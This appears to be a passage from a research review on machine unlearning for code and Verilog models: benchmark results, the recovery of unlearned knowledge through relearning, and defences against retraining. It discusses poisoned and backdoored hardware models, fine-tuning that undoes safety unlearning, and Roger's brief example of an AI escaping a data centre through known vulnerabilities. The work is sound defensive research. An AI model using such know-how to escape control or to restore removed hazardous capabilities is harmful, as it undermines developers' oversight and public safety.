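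Lang and colleagues then tried a second round of unlearning aimed at a single area that had survived the first. For Llama they chose "privilege escalation", which means gaining more control over a system than one's account allows, and had GPT-4o write additional forget data about it. The model's estimated mastery of that area fell, but its usefulness also declined slightly.

### The share of steps in an attack

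A third possibility is to divide an attack into steps and count those that need specifically malicious knowledge. AISI's 32-step network would be a natural place to start, but AISI has published how many steps a model completes without sorting the steps by the knowledge they require.

The make-up of a refusal test also has no bearing on how much of an attack is coding. In the first collection by Young and Moody, 80% of the requests are for code, but that percentage only describes what the benchmark writers chose to ask.

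Even a careful count of the attack steps a model can do would treat a five-minute step the same as one that takes weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that writing a program to exploit a newly patched vulnerability used to be the slowest part of such an attack, and that a model can now do it in hours. Attackers must still find vulnerable targets, deliver the code and get past detection systems, but a model that only writes the exploit could save them most of the time.

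Steps also depend on each other. If an attack has $n$ steps, all of them necessary, and the model completes step $i$ with probability $p_i$, its chance of finishing is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n.$$

A hypothetical model that completes each of an attack's 32 steps 98% of the time would finish the whole attack in 52% of attempts. If unlearning lowered its success rate to 50% on three steps that need specialised knowledge, only 9% of the total, it would finish in 7% of attempts. This calculation assumes one try per step and a single route through the network. With more tries, or a way around the difficult steps, the model would recover much of the loss.

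None of these fractions is the share of real misuse ability that comes from malicious training material. Wang and colleagues measured reproduction of text, Li and colleagues and Lang and colleagues measured answers to questions, and AISI measured progress on simulated networks. Measuring that share would require comparing how often people succeed in causing realistic harm with two models that differ only in their exposure to malicious material.

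### Specialised knowledge and unskilled users

Defenders of unlearning can accept that most of the work in an attack is ordinary programming and still want to remove a model's ability to do the rest. As the calculation with 32 steps shows, an attacker who cannot get past a few specialised steps gains little from skill at the others.

Roger thinks the information worth removing includes known classes of software vulnerabilities and known ways around a model's safety training, except in models that work on defence. He thinks a capable model could probably rediscover these given enough time, but that having to do so would still hinder it. In his example, an AI system tries to break out of a data centre when 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows are false. It cannot tell which are real, and trying a false one could expose it.

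Roger is concerned with an AI system that acts against its developers, but a similar argument applies to a human novice. An expert can recognise and repair a faulty answer, while a novice may not know which part is wrong, or even that something is missing. Removing the same knowledge could therefore make a large difference to the novice and almost none to the expert.

Roger acknowledges that honest users would also receive the planted false information. A student who asks how a certain weakness works could get an invented answer. Removing the knowledge without replacing it avoids that problem, but the model can then more readily answer that it does not know, and the novice learns to look elsewhere.

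A novice with internet access can often find what the model lacks and paste it into the conversation. Google's analysts have already seen attackers give models a collection of past vulnerability cases. However, the user has to know what to look for, and that may be part of what the model lacks. This is less of an obstacle with models that can search the web and run tools themselves.

Researchers could measure how much unlearning would slow a novice by giving some unskilled people the original model and others the unlearned one. The hardware contest that Knechtel and colleagues describe made no such comparison, so it cannot show whether unlearning would have stopped its novices or only delayed them by a few hours.

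## What unlearning does to harmless code generation

Engineers doing legitimate work need an unlearned model to keep writing code that compiles and meets the specification. In experiments, models have lost anywhere from almost none to nearly all of this ability, depending on the unlearning method, the forget set and the test. Most of these experiments made models forget harmless code, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of unlearning malicious designs.

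### Why code is easy to damage

A wrong word in an essay rarely makes the whole essay unreadable. In Verilog, a missing semicolon or a misspelt keyword can stop a design from compiling, and small errors add up quickly. If a design is 200 tokens long and the model has a probability $q$ of writing each token acceptably, the whole design is acceptable with probability

$$q^{200}.$$

This is 82% if $q$ is 99.9%, but 13% if $q$ is 99%. The numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a model can choose many names freely. Still, a loss of accuracy that readers would hardly notice in prose could ruin most of the circuits a model writes.

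Malicious designs also share most of their text with harmless ones. The word "module", for example, appears in each of the 835 designs that Wang and colleagues made a model forget. Liang and colleagues argue that standard methods damage hardware models so badly because they suppress such common syntax indiscriminately.

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much unlearning damages ordinary code generation. The researchers trained CodeLlama 7B, Meta's open-weight model for programming, on 100 code files until it had memorised them, and then applied four existing unlearning methods. The methods scored about 90% for forgetting, but the model's general programming score fell by more than 60%. Some of the unlearned models refused to write code. Others repeated a common token, such as a line break, or wrote code with broken syntax.

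*CircuitGuard* (2025), a proposal for making hardware models forget confidential designs, likewise requires the remaining RTL to be correct. It proposes judging forgetting by a circuit's structure and function as well as by text overlap.

### Verilog benchmarks after unlearning

Wang and colleagues tested how well models could still design circuits after unlearning. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 problems of the RTLLM benchmark along with their usual public data, made it forget those problems, and tested it on the 156 problems of VerilogEval. They did the reverse with another copy, so neither copy was tested on the problems it had been made to forget.

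The table gives the results after three epochs of unlearning. Each number counts the problems for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Method | VerilogEval, 1 attempt | VerilogEval, 15 attempts | RTLLM designs that compiled, 15 attempts | RTLLM designs that worked, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 14 | 21 | 24 | 3 |
| Preference optimisation | 23 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
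| NPO | 33 | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| RMU | 35 | 75 | 37 | 17 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 67 | 39 | 18 |
| Clean model | 38 | 83 | 39 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues report "a Pass@15 score of 75" for RMU, which is almost certainly a count of solved problems, as are the other scores in the table. The RTLLM columns include odd numbers such as 39, whereas percentages of 50 problems would all be even. If the scores are counts, the clean model solved 83 of 156 VerilogEval problems (53%) and the RMU model solved 75 (48%).

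RMU kept 90% of the clean model's score with 15 attempts, and SimNPO kept 81%. Gradient difference kept 25% and gradient ascent about 1%. Wang and colleagues describe the loss from unlearning as minimal, which is fair for RMU but not for the other methods.

The choice of forget set mattered as much as the method. After forgetting RTLLM, the model trained with preference optimisation solved three-quarters as many VerilogEval problems as the clean model. After forgetting VerilogEval, it produced only one RTLLM design that compiled, and that design did not work. NPO showed a similar contrast. VerilogEval has three times as many problems as RTLLM, so forgetting it probably took more training steps, but the two benchmarks also test different things.

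Gradient ascent damaged code generation abruptly. The model that forgot RTLLM still solved 78 VerilogEval problems within 15 attempts after one epoch, but only 27 after two and 1 after three. On the first attempt, it solved 48 after one epoch, compared with 38 for the clean model and 43 for the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlearning can improve code generation by removing harmful memorisation, and cite higher first-attempt scores for NPO and RMU. NPO reached 46, but RMU's best score was 39. The highest first-attempt score came from gradient ascent just before performance collapsed, so a temporary rise is poor evidence that a model has improved.

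With gradient difference, almost half of the RTLLM designs compiled within 15 attempts, but only three worked. Two epochs earlier, only one design had compiled. Training on the retain set seems to have restored much of the model's ability to write code that compiles, but not its ability to design a correct circuit. A developer who checked only whether the output compiled would have overestimated the recovery.

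All these models had forgotten benchmark problems. The paper's text and tables give no Pass@k score for the model that forgot the malicious designs. Wang and colleagues chose one epoch of SimNPO for those designs, so the closest available evidence is how the same setting affected the benchmark models. The model that forgot RTLLM solved 35 VerilogEval problems on the first attempt, compared with the clean model's 38. The model that forgot VerilogEval solved 5 RTLLM problems on the first attempt, compared with the clean model's 9.

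The loss could be larger after the model forgets malicious designs. The 835 malicious designs are over 16 times as many as the RTLLM problems and over five times as many as the VerilogEval problems. If Wang and colleagues used the same batch size throughout, one epoch on the malicious designs updated the model's parameters many more times than one epoch on either benchmark. Running VerilogEval on that model would show whether the loss is larger and would take little effort.

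### A method that protects Verilog's syntax

Liang and colleagues designed their method to forget Verilog designs without forgetting Verilog. It starts by marking the parts of each design that unlearning should leave alone. One mask covers reserved words, such as "module", "assign" and "wire". Another covers whole passages that the developer has enclosed between special markers. The method then calculates the average loss over the tokens that remain,

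$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{t\in V_i}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $V_i$ is the set of unmasked tokens in design $i$. The masked tokens still help the model predict what comes next, but the training does not push their own probabilities down.

The next step converts this loss into a bounded penalty:

$$\phi_i=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta(L_i-\gamma)}\right).$$

The penalty falls as the model forgets a design, and the push weakens with it, just as in SimNPO.

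Finally, the method averages the penalty only over designs whose penalty is still above a chosen floor, so training concentrates on those the model has not yet unlearned.

Liang and colleagues set $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0$, which makes the bounded penalty the same as SimNPO's forget loss except for the mask. Any advantage over SimNPO must therefore come from the mask, the floor or both. Liang and colleagues did not test the two separately, so a developer cannot tell which one matters.

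### How much ability the method preserved

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples from the RTL-Coder dataset for six epochs, long enough for the models to memorise much of the material. They then made each model forget 100, 200 or 300 of the examples, stopping when the memorisation score reached about 50%, the level expected for text the model has never seen. Gradient ascent and SimNPO took between two and seven epochs to reach that level, while the new method usually took one.

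The table gives the share of held-out RTL-Coder problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent, 10% forgotten | Gradient ascent, 30% forgotten | New method, 10% forgotten | New method, 30% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 49% | 40% | 3% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 55% | 54% | 28% | 55% | 53% |
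| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57% | 54% | 13% | 56% | 55% |

The methods differed most on CodeLlama. After forgetting 30% of the examples, it solved 3% of the problems with gradient ascent, 1% with SimNPO and 44% with the new method. The choice of method mattered less for smaller forget sets. When DeepSeek-Coder forgot 10% of the examples, it lost one percentage point with gradient ascent and nothing with SimNPO or the new method.

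Llama 3 8B did much worse than the others when made to forget 30% of the examples. Even with the new method, its score fell from 53% to 24%, and on a separate set of simple coding tasks it fell from 70% to 34%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its general-purpose design, as the other three models specialise in code. The result matters for hardware security because Mankali and colleagues poisoned Llama 3 8B and Wang and colleagues used the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. With 20% forgotten, however, Llama 3 still solved 49%.

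The losses were smaller on the public benchmarks. With 30% forgotten, CodeLlama's Pass@1 fell from 30% to 28% on VerilogEval and from 34% to 30% on RTLLM. Llama 3's fell from 35% to 28% on VerilogEval and from 36% to 30% on RTLLM. Liang and colleagues did not publish results on these benchmarks for gradient ascent or SimNPO, so it is unclear whether the new method's advantage would be as large there.

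The comparison with SimNPO may also be too favourable to the new method. The loss that Liang and colleagues give for SimNPO has no retain term, unlike Fan and colleagues' full version. Wang and colleagues did use a retain set, and after three epochs their SimNPO models still solved most of the problems that the clean model could solve. CodeLlama's score of 1% therefore reflects SimNPO without a retain set, and a careful developer should expect less damage. Liang and colleagues also left out RMU, which had preserved ability best in Wang and colleagues' VerilogEval test.

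### Would it work on malicious designs?

Liang and colleagues drew all their forget sets at random from ordinary RTL-Coder examples. These stood in for confidential circuits, leaked benchmarks and unsafe code, because there was no suitable public dataset of such hardware designs. The experiment is good evidence that a model can forget particular circuits and still write others, but it does not test whether a model stops producing sabotaged designs.

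The mask could even protect the sabotage. Liang and colleagues count operators, numbers and keywords among the tokens that form Verilog's "universal syntactic backbones". If the mask covers operators, unlearning puts no direct pressure on the minus sign in the adder example. Limiting the mask to reserved words would expose the minus sign to unlearning, but it would also expose the many correct operators.

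The floor raises another difficulty. Liang and colleagues set it to 0.35, and the loss at which a design drops out of training follows from the penalty formula:

$$\frac{2}{2.5}\log\!\left(1+e^{-2.5L}\right)=0.35 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L\approx 0.24.$$

A loss of 0.24 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-0.24}$, or about 79%. The new method therefore stops unlearning a design while the model can still predict most of its tokens easily. At this loss, SimNPO would still be unlearning at 71% of its initial maximum strength, so stopping early may explain much of why the new method does less damage to harmless code generation.

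This threshold is less strange than it sounds because RTL-Coder's designs are evidently so regular that a model can predict much of a new one. Before unlearning, the four models had average losses between 0.25 and 0.41 on held-out examples, equivalent to typical token probabilities between 78% and 66%. A design can also become less likely after it drops out, because training on other designs changes the same parameters. That may be why the memorisation scores reached about 50% even with such a low threshold.

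For malicious designs, the same setting would probably stop unlearning much too soon. The poisoned model in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave those designs an average probability of 79% per token before any unlearning, so many of them would already count as forgotten. To keep unlearning a typical design until its average fell to the clean model's 48%, a developer would have to lower the floor from 0.35 to about 0.12. The mask complicates this estimate because it removes easily predicted keywords from the average. The remaining tokens probably have a higher loss, which would make the designs drop out even earlier.

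Liang and colleagues chose a floor of 0.35 because it matched the validation loss after the first epoch of fine-tuning. But they compare the floor with the penalty $\phi$, which is on a different scale from the loss. Stopping at a loss of 0.35 would require a floor of about 0.28. The reported results do not depend on this reasoning being right, but a developer who applied it to another dataset could stop at an unintended point.

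A company may not need to change a poisoned model's parameters. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) presents a defence that works while the model is generating Verilog. In tests on three code models and two benchmarks, it lowered the average success rate of backdoor attacks from 89% to under 2% and maintained or improved the quality of the generated designs. The defence addresses hidden sabotage but does not address users who openly ask for a malicious circuit.

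### Forgetting parts of ordinary software

Jiang and colleagues proposed PROD, an unlearning method for code that specifies what the model should predict in place of the text to be forgotten. For each token in that text, PROD takes the original model's probabilities for the next token, sets the probability of the unwanted token to zero and scales up the others. It then keeps only the most likely alternatives that together account for 80% of the probability, and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities.

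Suppose a poisoned model has written the start of an adder and gives a 60% chance that the next symbol is a minus sign, 32% that it is a plus sign and 8% that it is something else. Removing the minus sign raises the plus sign's share to 32 out of 40, or 80%, which is enough to exclude every other option. PROD would then train the model to write a plus sign. Gradient ascent would only make the minus sign less likely, so the model could end up writing any symbol.

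However, PROD does this to every token in the passage to be forgotten. If the passage includes a keyword that has no sensible alternative, the model learns to write something wrong in its place. The method therefore works best when the developer can mark exactly which part of the code is unwanted. Precise marking also keeps the passages short, and Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting longer passages reduced the model's general ability more. For hardware, someone would need to locate the sabotage inside each malicious design, not just identify the design as malicious.

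Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on three kinds of unwanted code: whole copyrighted files, code with known security weaknesses, and calls to outdated library functions. The insecure set contained 1,916 examples in eight programming languages. They measured the remaining coding ability with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with automatic tests, and repeated each unlearning run five times.

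There is usually a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, so the study compared methods with a score called the Pareto dominance ratio. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both forgetting and usefulness and better on at least one. A higher ratio means a method dominates its rivals more often.

| Unwanted code | PROD | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted files | 0.418 | 0.153 (gradient ascent) |
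| Insecure code | 0.704 | 0.245 (NPO) |
| Outdated library functions | 0.580 | 0.516 (NPO) |

PROD led clearly on copyrighted and insecure code but only slightly on outdated functions. The ratio shows only how a model's trade-off compared with those of the other methods, not how much programming ability the model lost. None of the four other methods trained on a retain set, so the comparison leaves out one of the most common ways to limit damage.

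The insecure-code task is the closest of the three to malware, but insecure code is usually a mistake, not an attempt to cause harm. The task's forgetting score averages how little the answer resembles the original text and whether a scanning tool finds insecure lines in it. An empty answer would do well on both, so the score means little without a test of whether the model can still program. Three software developers compared answers without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred PROD's to each rival's in 76% to 92% of comparisons. A common reason they gave was that the other methods' answers were empty or messy.

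A later comparison was less favourable to PROD. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on three small code models (1.3 to 3 billion parameters) to stop them using outdated functions from eight Python libraries. Gradient difference had the best overall balance between forgetting and preserving other abilities. Gradient ascent and SimNPO caused strong forgetting but disrupted more of the models' useful behaviour.

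This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for Verilog, where gradient difference nearly destroyed the model and SimNPO preserved most of its ability. The two studies used different models, programming languages and settings. A call to an outdated function is also much shorter than a circuit, so unlearning it may disrupt the surrounding syntax less. A method's success on one kind of code is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

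Liu and colleagues also looked for damage that a general programming test could miss. They kept only cases where the original model had used the outdated function in at least one of five attempts, so that there was something to forget. After unlearning, they checked whether the model still used the other functions it had chosen for the same task, and whether it behaved as before on unrelated tasks. In one example, the model made five attempts at code to check whether an object was close to its goal, and these measured distance in several ways. Good unlearning would remove the attempt that used the outdated function and keep the rest.

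A similar check would suit malicious hardware. If a model could write several correct kinds of adder and a sabotaged one before unlearning, it should still be able to write all the correct ones afterward. Pass@k would not detect the loss of a fast design if the model could still write a slow one that passed the tests.

Liu and colleagues found that functions were harder to forget if the library had declared them outdated after the model's training data ended. This is probably because those functions were still standard in its training code, so the model had seen many good examples of their use. Techniques that appear in both malicious and legitimate programs could be hard to forget for the same reason.

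### Losses in computer science and defensive security

Tests of cybersecurity knowledge show where side effects are likely. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several unlearning methods on Zephyr 7B, one of the models used in the original WMDP work. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Cyberattacks | General knowledge | College computer science | Computer security |
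|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient difference | 29.9 | 57.5 | 49 | 37 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | 43.4 | 57.8 | 50 | 66 |
| Projected gradients | 32.5 | 57.8 | 50 | 62 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

Gradient ascent reduced every score to about the level of guessing or below. The model scored 15% in computer science, which is worse than guessing, so it may have had trouble answering in the required format.

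Gradient difference and RMU were more selective, and each lowered the college computer science score by only one point. But gradient difference lowered the computer security score by 28 points, even more than RMU did. The RMU row matches the results published with WMDP in 2024, so it may repeat them rather than confirm them independently.

SimNPO preserved the computer security score but hardly reduced the model's knowledge of attacks. Projected gradients, which remove the part of each update that would interfere with the material the model should keep, came closer to removing only the attack knowledge. They lowered the attack score by 11.5 points, well over half of its margin above guessing, and the computer security score by only 3 points.

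AGTAO, the new method in the study, tackles the same conflict between updates. At each step, it compares the gradient $g_f$ for forgetting with the gradient $g_r$ for retaining. If they point in opposing directions, a change that helps the model forget will also tend to damage what it should keep. The method then adds a penalty based on the angle between them:

$$R=\left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

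The penalty is zero when the gradients do not conflict. Without the penalty, the model's usefulness on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, fell from 0.59 to 0.39. The approach might help with Verilog, where gradients should often conflict because malicious and harmless designs overlap, but Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test it on code generation.

AGTAO raised the computer security score from 65% to 68% while lowering the attack score to the level of random guessing. If other researchers reproduce this, it would be strong evidence that unlearning doesn't have to sacrifice defensive knowledge. But the computer security test has only 100 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers.

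None of these questions required the model to write a program, so a steady college computer science score does not rule out a decline in code generation. Researchers would also need to test a model that has unlearned attack knowledge on benchmarks such as HumanEval and VerilogEval, and on practical tasks in finding and fixing security flaws.

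## Whether forgotten knowledge can be recovered

A model that scores badly on questions about cyberattacks may have lost the relevant knowledge, or it may still contain that knowledge without using it in its answers. The difference appears when somebody retrains the model, whether or not they intend to recover the knowledge.

Many researchers think that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, concludes that methods based on gradient ascent suppress a model's knowledge without erasing it. Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of methods and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data it was meant to forget.

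### Removal and suppression

A relearning test uses brief retraining to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If the knowledge is gone, retraining should restore no more of it than a model that never had it would learn from the same examples. Suppressed knowledge should return much faster. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies this idea to retraining on harmless data. Ideally, a model retrained from scratch without the forget set learns nothing about the forgotten material from such data, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

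The retraining examples must not give away the answers. Roger and Deeb, who had removed duplicate facts from WMDP, therefore split their facts into two groups. The model unlearns both groups, retrains on one and then answers questions about the other. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, follow the same design. Their scores can be turned into a percentage:

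$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{after relearning}-\text{after unlearning}}{\text{before unlearning}-\text{after unlearning}}.$$

If accuracy falls from 60% to 30% and then returns to 57%, the model has recovered 90% of what it lost. Recovering almost none of the lost accuracy suggests that the knowledge was removed, while recovering nearly all of it suggests that the knowledge was suppressed. Xiao and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88% from Roger and Deeb's tests.

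Retraining an unlearned model on some examples and testing it on others works well for isolated facts, because learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. It works less well for skills. A model trained on 400 sabotaged circuits might learn to sabotage a new one even if it had never seen a sabotaged circuit before that training. To test a hardware model fairly, researchers would have to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned sabotage and check whether the unlearned model learns faster.

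Shankar and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which unlearning has weakened the knowledge but not destroyed it. Such a model might not regain the knowledge after 20 steps of retraining but regain it after 2,000, so a relearning result means little unless the amount of retraining is reported.

### What brief retraining brings back

Shankar and colleagues describe a 2024 finding that brief retraining on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability of a model treated with RMU. Those examples could not have taught the model a hazardous subject, so most of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning. In another case they report, an intervention raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7% without changing its parameters. The score before unlearning was 64.4%.

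In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of examples from the forget set, or closely related to it, fully restored the knowledge of models unlearned with methods similar to RMU, but unrelated examples did not. Differences in the models or the training settings might explain why studies disagree about unrelated examples. The study still found strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Retraining on forgotten material from either biology or cybersecurity restored knowledge of the other. A biology text does not explain how to attack a computer, so the retraining must have revived knowledge the model already had.

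Forgotten knowledge of non-hazardous subjects can also be recovered. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) recovered forgotten information from news articles after 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set.

A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for its variant Adaptive RMU. Some of the other versions recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Relearning tests therefore also need to check that the model still works, especially for hardware, where several methods left models almost unable to write Verilog.

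### How the budget changes the result

The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B at five learning rates and counted the steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives some of their results at the lowest and highest rates.

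| Model | Accuracy at the start | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 63.1% after 46 steps |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 62.4% after 50 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |

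TAR is a method designed to resist retraining. It seems to work almost perfectly at the lowest learning rate, with a gain of less than two points after 510 steps, but it failed after 66 steps at the highest. None of the earlier unlearning methods that Rosati and colleagues tried withstood retraining once they varied the learning rate. A model whose developers had filtered its training data took longer to retrain, at 126 steps.

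Part of each gain probably came from new learning. The model that had never undergone unlearning also improved, from 48% to about 61%, so the retraining must have given it new knowledge or made it better at the test. Still, the model unlearned with RMU rose from near chance to 65% in 23 steps, which is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge had survived.

### Why forgetting is easy to undo

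Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the part of the model's activations that unlearning changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token has 4,096 activations at each layer, and these tend to vary together in patterns called principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. The dominant components mostly reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the minor ones carry details specific to particular texts.

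When Xiao and colleagues applied gradient ascent, it mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed these changes most easily, often by more than 90%. They found the same pattern with NPO and RMU. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change to component $k$ that $T$ steps of retraining undo is

$$\text{share undone}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ has reached 3 for a dominant component. Retraining has then undone 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, it has undone only 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps. The formula assumes that the model changes only a little during training, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts exact numbers.

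Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RepSelect*. The 50 strongest components of their biology forget set also accounted for 36% of the variation in harmless text on the same subject. The changes to a model during unlearning and relearning were about equally concentrated in these shared components. This would explain why unlearning both damages harmless abilities and is easily reversed. The overlap could be even greater for sabotaged hardware designs, which share so much text with clean ones.

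Shared syntax may also help a model recover forgotten knowledge. The subtitle of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls syntax "the hidden driver" of unlearning failures. If that also applies to Verilog, a company could partly undo the repair of a poisoned model just by fine-tuning it on harmless in-house designs, since every Verilog file uses the same syntax.

### Methods built to last

Other researchers argue that unlearning fails because it changes the wrong components, and that better methods can avoid this. Xiao and colleagues developed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss. This steers training towards the components that relearning is slow to restore.

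They combined MCU with two existing unlearning methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values. Some versions also used CIR, which filters common patterns out of each parameter update. The table gives their main results on WMDP-Cyber for Llama 3.1 8B. The share recovered is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | General knowledge | Cyberattack questions after unlearning | After relearning | Share recovered |
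|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
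| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

With the best combination in the table, the model lost almost no general knowledge and scored 31.6% after 100 epochs of retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This is the best evidence here that unlearning can last, and it concerns cybersecurity, which is closer to malware than biology is. However, adding MCU alone to RMU lowered the final score by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from CIR or from combining CIR with MCU.

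In the table, MLP Breaking with CIR left the model at 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, so part of the model's later gain was only a return to chance. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared versions that had forgotten equally well, at about 24%. After relearning, the version without MCU scored 38.9% and the version with it scored 32.6%, so MCU's advantage remained.

One method was more durable than MCU in an appendix test. Xiao and colleagues combined MLP Breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for parameters where small changes have little effect on the loss. This version scored 28.5% after relearning, three points lower than MCU. The held-out fifth of the 203 questions contains about 40, so the difference is roughly one question. The appendix also gives the same five numbers for another sharpness-aware version on two different datasets, which is probably a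 copying error.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has the original model and tries to restore its internal activations in the unlearned one. The version with CIR and MCU reached 28.7%, less than in the ordinary relearning test. This is encouraging, but an attacker who has the original model could use it instead of repairing the unlearned one.

RepSelect, the method that Sondej and colleagues propose, weakens the strongest components of each parameter update. They tested it on three models and five kinds of material, including WMDP-Cyber. After relearning, the drop in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five established methods, and general knowledge scores stayed within 1 to 2 percentage points of the original. Even a large ratio can reflect a modest improvement if the other methods achieved almost nothing. Every method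 had to stop before it changed the model's output on ordinary text by more than a small fixed amount, and on the biology questions only RepSelect made the models forget much within that limit.

In the experiments, longer unlearning runs produced stronger forgetting at first but weaker resistance to relearning. This suggests that a developer who keeps training until the unlearning score looks good could make the forgetting less durable.

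### Making a model harder to retrain

Some defences leave the knowledge where it is and try to slow the retraining. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, train a model before release so that later steps on harmful data achieve little. If $L_H$ is the loss on harmful data, a small step of length $\rho$ in the best direction changes it to about

$$L_H-\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert.$$

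The BECON method keeps the gradient $\nabla L_H$ small, so each step lowers the loss only slightly. It also gives the loss high curvature in some directions and almost none in others, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that suits them all.

Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to NPO and tested Zephyr 7B on WMDP's biology questions. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, the model answered 36% of the questions correctly with BECON and 63% with plain NPO. In another test, accuracy after three epochs was still 26% with BECON but had risen from 26% to 51% with plain NPO.

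BECON's protection weakened under heavier retraining. In a separate experiment with Llama 2 7B, an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful requests and answers. After 5 epochs, 1% of the BECON-protected model's answers to malicious requests were harmful, compared with 43% for TAR. After 100 epochs, the figures were 53% and 55%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

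Rosati and colleagues proposed SpecDef, which alters some of a model's parameters so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary training becomes unstable. When the alteration was strong enough, training broke down at every learning rate they tried, usually within a few dozen steps. The model's general abilities hardly changed, but SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, so honest users could not adapt the model either.

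A knowledgeable attacker can provably undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The attacker does this by making the model larger. Squaring the strength of the defence only about doubles the enlargement required, so a stronger version of the same idea would not solve the problem. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, faster training would not be enough to recover it, because the attacker would also have to find material to teach it again.

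### Reconstruction and resupply

Even if unlearning removed the information perfectly, a capable model could work it out from what it still knows, or a user could supply it in a request, as Roger points out.

A relearning test would not reveal either problem. A model retrained from scratch without examples of one class of malicious design has no suppressed knowledge of those designs to recover, but it might still reinvent one from its knowledge of ordinary circuits and a description of the effect the user wants.

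How often a model would reconstruct forgotten knowledge is an open question, because the relearning studies mostly test isolated facts, which a model can rarely deduce. A model has more chance of reconstructing a programming technique because it can write a program, run it and correct its mistakes. It might still need more attempts than before, or might never find a subtle version that passes a design team's checks. Roger expects reconstruction to become easier as models improve.

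Sondej and colleagues tested something close to resupplying the missing knowledge by placing 5 or 10 examples in the request. They report that a few examples can bring back behaviour forgotten through existing unlearning methods, whereas RepSelect was almost completely resistant. But the examples did not include the answers to the test questions, so the results show whether a hint can revive knowledge the model still has. They provide little evidence about what happens when a user pastes in the exact missing information.

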